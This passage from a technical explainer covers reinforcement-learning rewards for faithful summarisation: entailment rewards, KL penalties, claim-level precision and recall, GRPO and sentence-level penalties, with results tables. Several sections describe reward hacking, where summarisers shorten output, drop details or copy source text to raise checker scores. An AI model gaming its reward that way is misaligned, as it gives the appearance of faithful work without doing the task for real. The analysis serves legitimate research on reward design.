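The entailment part of the reward is given only at the last token, which marks the end of the summary, because the classifier was trained to judge complete statements. The logarithm makes the reward most sensitive to changes in summaries that the classifier gives a very low probability of entailment. Raising that probability from 0.01 to 0.30 adds 3.4 to the reward, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only 0.04.

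The other part is the KL penalty. Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, a T5 summariser that had learned by imitating XSum references. If the policy now gives a token more probability than the starting model does, the logarithm is negative and the reward falls. Over the whole summary, the total is

$$
R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log p(x \vDash y) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}
$$

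The last logarithm, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

The derivation of REINFORCE assumed that the reward doesn't depend on $\theta$, but this reward does. Roit and colleagues show that the extra term in the gradient averages to zero, for the same reason a baseline's contribution does, so the usual policy gradient still works.

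### How α can reverse the ranking of two summaries

Suppose the policy can write two summaries of an article. The faithful one has an entailment probability of 0.95 and a log-ratio $\log(\pi_0/\pi_\theta)$ of −2, so the policy is now about 7.4 times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The unsupported one has an entailment probability of 0.30 and a log-ratio of 0, so its probability hasn't changed.

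| $\alpha$ | Faithful summary | Unsupported summary |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | −0.25 | −1.08 |
| 0.2 | −0.44 | −0.96 |
| 0.5 | −1.03 | −0.60 |

The faithful summary gets a higher reward than the unsupported one at $\alpha = 0.1$, but a lower one at $\alpha = 0.5$. The order changes at $\alpha \approx 0.37$, where the faithful summary's advantage in entailment equals its penalty, $1.153(1-\alpha) = 2\alpha$.

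The formula also determines where training would end if the policy could take any form. The average of $R$ is highest for

$$
\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; p(x \vDash y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}
$$

The exponent is 9 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 4 at $\alpha = 0.2$. Relative to the starting model, the odds of the faithful summary over the unsupported one would grow by a factor of about 32,000 in the first case and 100 in the second. Real training achieves only part of this increase, but a small change in $\alpha$ can clearly have a large effect. The method is also limited because, under the formula, a summary that the starting model would almost never write remains improbable however well the source supports it.

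### The training loop

Roit and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which the policy (the actor) trains alongside a critic like Chen and Bansal's. The critic starts as a copy of the summariser, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes a summary for each article in a batch of 32.
2. The classifier scores each summary against its article, and the starting model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
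3. The critic predicts the final score after every token of the summary.
4. The policy and the critic both update, the policy towards tokens that did better than predicted and the critic towards more accurate predictions.

The critic matters because the classifier doesn't point to the unsupported words. Let $V$ be the critic's prediction. The update for token $t$ uses the advantage

$$
A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} 0.95^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})
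$$

Leaving the KL penalty aside, $r_t$ is zero until the last token, so $\delta_t$ is the change in the critic's prediction when the token appears. In one of Roit and colleagues' examples, an article reported a recent fall in a company's profits and a warning from the year before, and the imitation model wrote that profits had fallen "for the second year in a row". If the critic's prediction dropped from −0.2 to −1.2 over that phrase, training would make its tokens less probable. The drop would not affect words after the phrase. It would count against earlier words, but its effect would shrink by 5% per token, so a word ten tokens earlier would still get 60% of it. This locates the error more precisely than one score for the whole summary, but still far from exactly.

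Two adjustments kept training stable. Roit and colleagues trained only the critic for the first 5,000 of the 20,000 steps, since updates based on a critic's poor predictions can damage a policy that already summarises well. They also summed the KL terms and applied them to the summary as a whole instead of token by token.

None of these steps uses a reference summary, so the method can train on articles that nobody has summarised. The references still influence the result, because the starting model learned from them and the KL penalty pulls the policy towards that model. On XSum, this pulls the policy towards references that are mostly unfaithful.

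The method needs a lot of computation. One run of the largest model took about 17 hours on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and the main search for good settings took 24 runs, or 1,088 chip-days.

### Results on XSum

Roit and colleagues report two versions, a lightly regularised one with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a sampling temperature of 1, and a more strongly regularised one with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a temperature of 0.3. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of $\alpha$, because the temperature also differs, and a lower temperature makes the model choose its most probable tokens more often. In a wider set of runs that varied both settings, a smaller $\alpha$ and a higher temperature each raised the entailment rate and lowered ROUGE.

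Two imitation methods used the same classifier without reinforcement learning. One removed the references that the classifier rejected, which left 60% of the training set. The other kept every reference and labelled each one as entailed or not, then prompted the model for an entailed summary of each new article. The table shows the results for models with 11 billion parameters.

| Training | Entailment rate | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Length in tokens |
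|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 41.1 | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Imitation, filtered references | 74.5% | 43.0 | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Imitation, labelled references | 71.6% | 43.3 | 45.2 | 20.9 |
| Entailment reward, stronger regularisation | 83.2% | 48.4 | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, light regularisation | 94.7% | 54.8 | 41.8 | 17.7 |

The entailment rate is the share of summaries that the classifier gives an entailment probability above 0.5. The same classifier supplied the reward, so the rate was almost certain to rise. Q², a separate question-answering checker similar to FEQA, played no part in training, so the 14-point rise in its score is better evidence of improvement. ROUGE-1 fell under light regularisation, as it had with Cao and colleagues' entity penalties.

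Human ratings give the most direct evidence. For 100 test articles, three raters from a pool of 11 trained workers answered four yes-or-no questions about each summary.

| Training | Supported by the article | Captures the main idea | Concise | Understandable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 99.0% |
| Imitation, filtered references | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 96.3% |
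| Entailment reward, stronger regularisation | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 98.0% |
| Entailment reward, light regularisation | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 98.7% |

The published margins of error are about five points, but they treat the three ratings of each summary as independent. Even if the three raters had always agreed, leaving only 100 independent judgments, the gain from 27.3% to 56.6% would be too large to be due to chance. In that case, though, chance could explain the difference between filtering and ordinary imitation.

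The gains in salience (capturing the main idea) and conciseness surprised Roit and colleagues, who had expected a trade-off. The lightly regularised model beat the journalists' references, which scored 62.6% for the main idea and 30.3% for conciseness. The wording of the questions helps to explain this, because the guidelines defined a concise summary as one without details beyond the article's key information. A model that drops details can only gain on that question. Raters were not asked whether the summary had lost a useful detail, so the ratings show that the summaries kept the main idea, but not how much other information they kept.

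### Comparison with training on human preferences

An alternative is to learn the reward from people's choices between summaries, as Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did in 2020. Their reward reflects overall quality, including coverage, but it requires new human judgments for each task. Roit and colleagues trained their model on TL;DR, the collection of Reddit posts, and compared its summaries with those OpenAI had released. They also tested both models on CNN/DailyMail articles without further training.

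| Test set | Training | Entailment rate | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TL;DR | Imitation | 94.1% | 74.3 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| TL;DR | Entailment reward | 99.4% | 77.6 | 36.6 | 26.6 |
| TL;DR | Human preferences | 94.6% | 74.2 | 33.7 | 37.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Imitation | 92.5% | 69.5 | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Entailment reward | 95.0% | 71.1 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
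| CNN/DailyMail | Human preferences | 91.5% | 70.4 | 32.5 | 32.7 |

As measured by the classifier, the entailment reward cut unsupported summaries on TL;DR from 5.9% to 0.6%, and the preference-trained model did little better than imitation. But only the entailment-trained model had learned to raise the entailment rate, so this measure favours it. The preference-trained model's TL;DR summaries are also 40% longer, which gives them more chances to contain an error. On Q², the entailment-trained model still does better, but by a smaller margin. Nobody asked people to compare the two models' summaries, so the result doesn't show which readers would prefer, or how many of the extra details in the longer summaries were useful.

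### Errors that the classifier accepted

After the policy was trained with light regularisation, the classifier accepted 94.7% of its summaries, but raters judged only 56.6% supported. Some of this gap comes from different standards, since raters had to answer "no" for any slight deviation. The gap already existed before training, when the figures were 63.9% and 27.3%. Both measures rose by about 30 points, which suggests that the policy mostly improved in ways people could see rather than learning to fool the classifier.

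Training against the entailment reward reduced the share of summaries that raters found unsupported from 72.7% for the imitation model to 43.4%. The share that the classifier rejected fell from 36.1% to 5.3%. The classifier could therefore have caught at most half of the unsupported summaries before this training and, if the 100 rated articles are typical, at most one in eight afterwards. More training against the same classifier could remove few of the remaining errors, because the reward penalises few of them.

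By majority vote, raters found 39 of the lightly regularised model's 100 summaries unsupported. Roit and colleagues examined the phrases the raters had marked and found that the problem was local in 28 of the summaries, usually an added name, number, place or job title. Five summaries contradicted the article, and five contained major inventions.

In one case, the article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. Roit and colleagues accept the title as true but count it as an error because the article doesn't give it. However, a Kevin O'Malley was US ambassador to Ireland from 2014 to 2017, and if he is the man in the article, "Irish Ambassador" names the wrong country.

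The classifier labelled most of these local additions as supported. Roit and colleagues suggest that world knowledge from its training may have interfered with how it assessed the article. A classifier that associates O'Malley with an embassy in Dublin may treat the title as supported. A reward based on such a classifier would fail to penalise the plausible background that summarisers tend to add.

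### What changed in the summaries

To see how the policy became more faithful, Roit and colleagues followed the summaries of 200 validation articles through training with stronger regularisation, at intervals of 4,000 steps. In 60 cases the classifier's verdict changed between one interval and the next, nearly always from rejected to accepted and usually only once. The main participants and the central statement mostly stayed the same. Some summaries changed in more than one way:

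| Change | Summaries | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| A detail disappears | 27 | Two people arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" become two people arrested |
| The central claim changes | 16 | An official who said that Boko Haram was no longer a threat now denies that it attacked a mosque |
| A broader description replaces a detail | 13 | Astronauts who "landed in Florida" have now "returned to Earth" |
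| A participant or other element changes | 8 | One footballer's name replaces another's |

The footballer example got worse, changing from accepted to rejected. The two most common remedies for an unsupported detail are leaving it out and describing it more broadly. They appear in up to 40 of the 60 cases, and both make the summary less specific.

Roit and colleagues had also worried that the policy would copy from the article, which is a safe way to satisfy an entailment classifier. Under light regularisation, the share of words in its summaries that also appeared in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, but the copied stretches stayed short. Copying is a larger problem with long answers that draw on retrieved documents. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows that models in that setting raise faithfulness rewards by copying, and that common defences only shift the problem elsewhere.

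### Why an entailment reward favours short summaries

If a source entails a statement, it usually also entails the same statement with a detail removed. An article that entails "The bakery closed on Monday after a fire" also entails "The bakery closed". Removing a word can make a statement false, as when the police-cadet summary lost its "if", but a less detailed summary is generally more likely to be entailed.

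Suppose a summary contains four details and the classifier gives each an independent 0.9 chance of being supported. The whole summary then has an entailment probability of 0.66 and a reward of −0.42. Dropping any two details raises these to 0.81 and −0.21, even if the source supports all four. Only the KL penalty discourages the omission, and only because the starting model tends to write longer summaries.

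Much of the shortening on XSum was desirable. The average lengths and the share of words found in the article imply that the imitation model's summaries contained an average of about 6.7 words absent from the article, and the lightly regularised model's about 4.4. This difference of about 2.3 words is more than half of the four words by which the average summary shrank. But words absent from the article aren't always unsupported, and the rest of the reduction was in words the article did contain.

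Roit and colleagues trained T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters under the same settings. The entailment rate rose for all three. The two larger models changed their summary length only slightly, but the smallest ended up writing summaries half as long as the references. This is reward hacking, since the smallest model raised its score by including less information.

Roit and colleagues offer two possible explanations, which they did not test separately. A larger policy may be better able to score well on the classifier while keeping the KL penalty low. The starting model is also the same size as the policy, and a larger one may more reliably give uninformative summaries a low probability, which would make the penalty more effective. The smaller model did not always collapse, however. For the published test results, they sampled from it at a temperature of 0.3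 to avoid the instability, and its summaries shortened only from 20.5 to 17.7 tokens.

### Later experiments with similar rewards

A larger model than the one that collapsed also learned to write shorter summaries. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) repeated the XSum experiment with a 770-million-parameter policy and their own smaller entailment classifiers, also trained on ANLI. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Summaries from Roit and colleagues' policy of the same size had barely changed in length, so policy size can't be the whole explanation. The classifiers and other training settings also differed, and any of these could be responsible.

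Eisenstein and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of five classifiers, each trained from scratch with a different random seed. Averaging can help when one classifier makes a mistake that the others don't. Here it made little difference, because all five gave high scores to short, unspecific summaries. Those scores were often correct, since the source often does entail a short summary.

Another approach changes the model that the penalty refers to. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, trained a small T5 summariser with the same kind of entailment reward, but pulled it towards a summariser 12 times its size instead of towards its own starting point:

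$$
(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{D}\left(\pi_{\text{large}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)\right]
$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities for the next token differ. The small model's summaries became more consistent with their sources than the large model's, and scored higher on ROUGE-2 than those from Roit and colleagues' method. This fits the idea that a small model needs a stronger model to hold it in place. But the larger model had learned from XSum references too, so part of the ROUGE gain may consist of matching their unsupported details. As in the original experiment, a larger $\alpha$ gave higher ROUGE and a smaller gain in consistency.

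The same tension appears in more recent language models. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, against a judge that marks unsupported stretches of text. The reward is 1 if the judge marks nothing. Otherwise it is minus the marked share of the text, so a response that is 10% unsupported gets a reward of −0.1. Removing the last marked phrase therefore brings by far the largest gain, which favours cautious writing.

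With this reward alone, the model quickly settled on shorter, risk-averse responses, and its scores on general writing tasks fell by about half. Yu and colleagues then added a reward for good writing, which the model received only when the judge found no unsupported content.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Summaries judged unsupported | Creative writing | Hard general prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None beyond the original model | 7.34% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
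| Support reward only | 0.72% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.73% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| Writing reward only after passing the judge | 1.08% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

The conditional reward kept most of the gain in support without the loss in writing quality. The order of the training data also mattered. The last row shows results from a schedule that moved from mostly creative writing to mostly tasks that require support from a source. The reverse order gave an unsupported rate of 9.64%, higher than without training.

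The judge that supplied the reward also measured all the rates of unsupported summaries, and each result comes from a single run. On a separate set of human-labelled summaries, this judge detected only 61% of those with unsupported content. A reported rate near 1% therefore can't establish that 99% of the summaries are faithful, and the 94.7% from Roit and colleagues has the same limitation.

*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes training a model to write clinical notes, using a reward that checks both whether the source supports each claim and whether important claims are missing. The reward needs no human-written references. In an evaluation by GPT-5, the trained model's notes had fewer omissions and less unsupported content.

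## How can the penalty reach single claims without making summaries say less?

Roit and colleagues' entailment reward gives each summary a single score. The score doesn't show which claim lacks support, and a policy can raise it by including less information, as happened on XSum. Checking each claim separately identifies the unsupported ones, but on its own it still rewards a model for leaving information out.

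### Rewarding the share of supported claims

To compute a claim-level reward, a language model first splits the summary into claims. A support checker then compares each claim with the source, and the reward is the share of claims that pass. For a summary with $n$ claims, of which the source supports $s$, this share is the precision

$$
P = \frac{s}{n}
$$

The score depends on how finely the program splits the text. In the bakery example, the source reports a fire, so the summary "The bakery on Mill Street closed on Monday after a flood" scores 0 as a single claim. Split into four claims, about the street, the closure, the day and the flood, it scores 0.75. Different checkers also work best with claims of different sizes, so *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trains the splitter by reinforcement learning, rewarding splits that lead the checker to the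 right verdict.

Precision favours short summaries. A summary with ten claims, eight of them supported, scores 0.8, while one with only two claims, both supported, scores 1.0 despite containing a quarter as many supported claims. Suppose a summary has $n$ claims, $s$ of them supported, so its precision is $P = s/n$. If the model adds a claim that has probability $q$ of being supported, the expected precision becomes $(s+q)/(n+1)$, which is higher than $P$ only if $q > P$. Once every claim in the summary is supported, adding one that might not be lowers the expected reward.

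A reward for recall works against this. It needs a list of the source's key facts and a way to count how many of them the summary conveys. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) does the counting with a prompt: a language model reads the summary and the list, answers yes or no for each fact, and gives the lines of the summary that convey it. Suppose the source has ten key facts and each supported claim conveys a different one:

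| Summary | Precision | Recall | Sum | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two claims, both supported | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Ten claims, eight supported | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.64 |

Adding recall reverses the order, but it also makes some guesses worthwhile. With $K$ key facts, a new claim that would convey one more of them raises the expected sum whenever

$$
q > \frac{K}{K+n+1}\,P
$$

For the two-claim summary, the threshold is 0.77. For a summary that already has nine supported claims, it is 0.50, so adding a tenth claim with a 60% chance of being right would raise the expected reward. Giving precision three times the weight of recall would raise that threshold to 0.75. A designer who adds recall therefore has to decide how much risk of error to accept for an extra fact.

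Multiplying two terms instead of adding them prevents a high score on one from making up for a failure on the other. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) evaluates summaries by multiplying the share of the source's main points that a summary keeps by the share of supporting details that it leaves out. An empty summary would score 0 on the first term and 1 on the second, and a full copy of the source would score 1 and 0. Both get 0 when the terms are multiplied, but would get 1 if they were added. The measure suits news and executive briefings better than clinical trial protocols or audit reports, whose readers need the details.

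### Comparing several summaries of one source

Any combination of precision and recall still gives each summary a single score, so the penalty for an unsupported claim also applies to the supported claims in that summary. Sampling several summaries of the same source helps, because training then makes an unsupported claim less likely if it appears mostly in the low-scoring summaries.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, works in this way. The policy writes $G$ summaries of one source, and each summary's advantage is its distance from the group's mean reward $\bar r$, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

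$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}
$$

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so it needs no critic. The next table gives the advantages for four summaries of a source with ten key facts, first with precision as the reward and then with precision plus recall.

| Supported claims | Precision | Advantage | Precision plus recall | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 of 2 | 1.0 | +0.86 | 1.2 | −0.24 |
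| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | +0.86 | 1.5 | +0.72 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.8 | −0.12 | 1.6 | +1.04 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.5 | −1.59 | 0.8 | −1.53 |

With precision alone, training makes the two-claim summary more probable and the ten-claim summary less probable. Adding recall reverses both changes.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), which uses GRPO with a reward for topics and length, gives the full objective. With $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the summaries, training maximises the average of

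$$
\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})
$$

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a summary with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is 1.2 times as probable as when the policy generated it. The last term is the KL penalty, with strength $\beta$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

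Dividing by the standard deviation gives each source a similar influence on training, but it also magnifies small differences. If a checker scores four summaries 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last gets an advantage of +1.73. This is larger than any advantage in the table, though the 0.01 difference may be only noise in the checker.

### Testing what another model can reconstruct

Listing key facts for every source takes work, and the list may not suit every reader. An alternative is to test how much of the source another model can recover from the summary. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, used this idea to train a two-billion-parameter model that summarises the histories of AI agents, language models that work through long tasks in many steps. The reward involves three other steps after the model has written a summary $y$:

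1. A program divides the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random.
2. A second language model, which doesn't change during training, reads the summary and the visible text and tries to rewrite the hidden blocks.
3. A third model compares each rewritten block with the original. Precision $p_i$ is the share of the rewritten content that the original supports, and recall $c_i$ is the share of the original content that the rewriting recovers.

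For $m$ hidden blocks and a maximum summary length $L_{\max}$, the reward is

$$
R(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i + c_i) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{L_{\max}}
$$

The reward includes a length penalty because a summary that repeated most of the history would make reconstruction easy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value that worked best, using the whole length allowance reduces the reward by 0.1, while precision and recall together can contribute up to 2. Going from half the allowance to all of it increases the reward if the sum of precision and recall rises by more than 0.05.

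Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on about 5,000 histories, sampling eight summaries of each. They compared it with the same small model before training, and with a version rewarded by a language model that judged its summaries directly. The table shows how well an agent performed on web research and software repair, and how well a model answered questions about long conversations.

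| Text available to the agent | Web research (F1) | Software faults fixed | Memory questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | 0.52 | 63% | 0.77 |
| Summary, no training | 0.29 | 51% | 0.43 |
| Summary, direct judge reward | 0.41 | 54% | 0.36 |
| Summary, reconstruction reward | 0.48 | 59% | 0.47 |

The reconstruction reward recovered most of what the untrained summariser lost on the two agent tasks, at about a quarter of the cost of using the full history. The memory questions show how much the summaries still omit. Raising the length penalty to $\lambda = 0.2$ made this worse, lowering the web research score to 0.45 and the memory score to 0.38.

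This design rewards supported content only indirectly. Precision is measured on the rewritten blocks, so an invented statement in the summary lowers the reward only if the second model repeats it. The second model can also invent something itself and lower the score of a faithful summary. Zhang and colleagues tested how useful the summaries were to agents but didn't measure their faithfulness afterwards.

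### Comparing probabilities with and without the source

*MaxIM* points out that rewards based on reconstruction can also miss an invented sentence placed beside true ones, because such a sentence need not make the source any harder to reconstruct. *MaxIM* therefore measures support in the other direction, by how much more probable the source makes the summary.

MaxIM's summariser reads a research paper in passages of 500 tokens and rewrites its summary after each one, with a limit of 500 tokens. Let $H$ be the previous summary together with the new passage, and $\varnothing$ a placeholder with no content. A separately trained model $q$ then scores a summary of $T$ tokens:

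$$
r_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{q(y_t \mid y_{<t}, H)}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \varnothing)}
$$

Cao and colleagues compared probabilities in a similar way for entities, but this reward covers every token. A name with probability 0.6 given $H$ and 0.02 without it contributes 3.4. An invented name with probability 0.05 in both cases contributes 0, which lowers the average. Common words such as "the" also contribute little, however faithful the sentence is. Because the reward is an average, training still doesn't apply the penalty to the invented name itself.

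Training combines this consistency reward with a reward for how much the summary helps $q$ predict the answers to later questions and a reward for success on the task itself. The two rewards that come from $q$ fade to zero between 45% and 60% of the way through training. After that, only the task reward remains, so training no longer rewards support directly. Keeping both rewards from $q$ at full strength throughout lowered the score on questions about the papers from 66.4% to 57.1%.

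After training, GPT-4.1 measured how well each claim was supported. The table covers 338 papers and 500 conversations, and the conversation summaries track what a user wants. For the question score, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and declining to answer earns nothing.

| Training | Question score, papers | Precision, papers | Supported claims per paper | Precision, conversations | Supported claims per conversation |
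|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None, prompt only | 31.3% | 98.0% | 33.0 | 84.4% | 18.7 |
| Task reward only | 54.4% | 98.4% | 47.3 | 87.5% | 23.1 |
| Without consistency reward | 51.5% | 98.4% | 49.9 | 89.8% | 22.0 |
| Without task reward | 50.3% | 98.1% | 63.4 | 85.2% | 20.5 |
| All three rewards | 66.4% | 97.5% | 54.0 | 91.8% | 40.3 |

On the papers, a reward for precision alone would rank the full system last of the five, although its summaries were the most useful for answering questions. The percentages imply that its summaries contain about 1.4 unsupported claims each, compared with 0.8 for the task reward alone, but also nearly seven more supported claims. For most readers, the additional supported claims would outweigh the additional unsupported ones.

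The evidence that the consistency reward itself improves support comes from the conversations, where it reduced the share of claims that contradicted the source from 6.5% to 4.3%. The share fell because the full system's summaries contained many more correct claims. The number of contradictions per summary hardly changed, at about 1.9 with the consistency reward and 1.6 without it. The consistency reward also depends on the task reward. Without the task reward, 10.5% of claims contradicted the conversation, about the same share as with no training.

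### Support as a small part of a broad reward

In conversations among several people, a summary can also attribute a statement or promise to the wrong speaker. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, trained summarisers for such conversations with GRPO and a reward in four parts:

| Part of the reward | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Similarity of meaning to the reference | 1.0 |
| Overlap with the reference (mean of three ROUGE scores) | 0.5 |
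| Closeness to the reference's length | 0.3 |
| Score from a language-model judge | 1.0 |

The judge's score gives 40% of its weight to covering the key information, 30% to understanding what speakers imply, 20% to faithfulness and 10% to conciseness. Because this score is only part of the reward, faithfulness accounts for about 7% of the total. The reward for matching the reference's length discourages the model from saying very little to score well.

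Mei, Zuo and colleagues also computed claim-level precision, but only to evaluate the finished models. A separate checker, HHEM-2.1-Open, compared each claim with the conversation. On SAMSum, a set of short English chats, adding the judge's score to the other three parts raised precision from 68.5% to 83.5% for a Qwen3 model that reasoned before writing, and from 66.6% to 79.6% when the model wrote without reasoning first. ROUGE-1 fell by 1 to 1.5 points.

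These are large gains for a criterion with so little weight. The experiment added all four of the judge's criteria at once, so the emphasis on coverage or implied meaning may also have contributed. The human references scored only 75.5%. The trained model's summaries may stay closer to the source than the human references do, or the checker may reject inferences that a human reader would accept. Mei and colleagues didn't report recall of key facts, so the results can't show whether the more precise summaries also left more out. They omitted the judge's score for their Chinese dataset because the checker could not process Chinese.

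### Penalties for single sentences in reasoning tasks

Researchers working on question answering have attached penalties to the exact sentence at fault. In this task, a model reads a passage, writes out its reasoning and then answers. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called FaithRL. If the answer is correct, a support checker gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 or −1, and every token in the sentence receives that reward. If the answer is wrong, every token receives −1.

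Suppose a correct answer follows four sentences of reasoning, and the passage doesn't support the third. The rewards are +1, +1, −1 and +1. If the average token reward in the group is 0.4, the advantages are +0.6, +0.6, −1.4 and +0.6, so training discourages only the third sentence. A precision reward would give all four sentences the same score of 0.75.

When the checker finds an unfaithful sentence in the reasoning, FaithRL also removes that sentence and everything after it, then has the model continue from that point. If the original version earns a reward of $R$ and the new one earns $R'$, the shared opening receives $(R+R')/2$ on average. Relative to that average, the old continuation receives $-(R'-R)/2$ and the new one $+(R'-R)/2$. With rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, the opening gets 0.5, the old continuation loses 0.3 and the new one gains 0.3.

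The table shows average results on five question-answering datasets for a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether the passage supported each answer.

| Training | Answers judged faithful | Answer accuracy (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| FaithRL without the second attempt | 67.2% | 54.3 |
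| FaithRL without the penalty for repeated phrases | 74.1% | 54.7 |
| FaithRL without the penalty for redundant sentences | 77.9% | 61.1 |

The second attempt contributed most. Without it, the sentence rewards improved accuracy but left faithfulness almost unchanged from before training. The penalties for repetition are meant to stop a model from collecting rewards by padding its reasoning with true but useless sentences.

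In the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning for correct answers on news articles, the share of unfaithful sentences also fell, from 21.0% to 7.5%. For the slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B, FaithRL raised the share of faithful answers only from 90.1% to 91.5%, while rewarding correct answers alone lowered it to 81.8%.

A summariser could use the same sentence penalties and second attempts, but summarisation has no single correct answer. In FaithRL, the need to answer correctly discourages the model from dropping necessary steps. In summarisation, recall of key facts would have to discourage omissions instead.

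### A minimum for every claim

An average can hide a single fabrication. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, address this in another reasoning task, in which a model searches medical sources, lists the evidence for its answer and cites a source for each claim. An entailment classifier scores each claim against the passages it cites, and a claim with no citation scores 0. If $f_i$ is the score of claim $i$ out of $n$, the faithfulness reward is

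$$
r_{\text{faith}} =
\begin{cases}
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i & \text{if every } f_i > 0.7 \\
-0.5 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The model gets credit for a correct answer only if $r_{\text{faith}}$ is positive. Leaving aside two smaller terms, which concern the relevance and number of searches, the total reward is

$$
r = r_{\text{answer}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}}
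$$

Suppose a correct answer rests on ten claims, nine that score 0.95 and an invented one that scores 0.05. Their average is 0.86, so without the minimum the total would be 1.43, almost the same as the 1.48 for ten claims at 0.95. With the minimum, the invented claim reduces the total to −0.25.

Chen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on medical exam questions. They used GPT-5.5, which played no part in training, to judge whether the cited passages supported the claims in answers to 800 of the questions. They also used it to compare the claims with lists three physicians had written of the evidence a good answer should contain.

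| Training | Answers correct | Claims without support from their citations | Overlap with physicians' claims (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Reward without any faithfulness terms | 74.8% | 28.5% | 61.3 |
| Faithfulness reward, but credit for every correct answer | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Withholding credit for correct answers with unsupported evidence cut the rate of unsupported claims from 12.8% to 4.7% without reducing accuracy. The versions with and without this rule both include the minimum for each claim, and Chen and colleagues report no comparison with a plain average, so the separate effect of the minimum is unknown.

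The reward doesn't account for completeness, so a single well-supported claim could earn the highest faithfulness score. The overlap score is a useful check because it includes recall. The model covered more of the physicians' evidence after training, so it can't have reduced its error rate simply by listing less.

Training a summariser with such a minimum might again favour short summaries, as a single entailment score does, because each extra claim is another chance to fail. A designer would need to offset this by adding recall or a fixed length. Even in the medical task, doubling the weight on faithfulness from 0.5 to 1.0 made the model hedge and lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 74.1%, though it raised the overlap with the physicians' claims from 82.6 to 86.2.

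## How reliable are the automatic checks used as rewards?

Support checkers make mistakes even before any summariser trains against them. The best ones find roughly three-quarters of the unsupported statements in summaries by recent language models. MiniCheck, a much smaller model trained for the task, found only about a quarter in one test. The mistakes also follow patterns. Some checkers score a summary higher when it contains an empty phrase, and others accept statements that are true but missing from the source.

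### Four kinds of checker

Support checkers reach a verdict in four main ways:

- Question-answering checkers, such as FEQA and QuestEval, write questions and compare the answers that the source and the summary give.
- Entailment checkers estimate whether one text follows from another. SummaC does this for pairs of sentences, one from the source and one from the summary, and combines the results.
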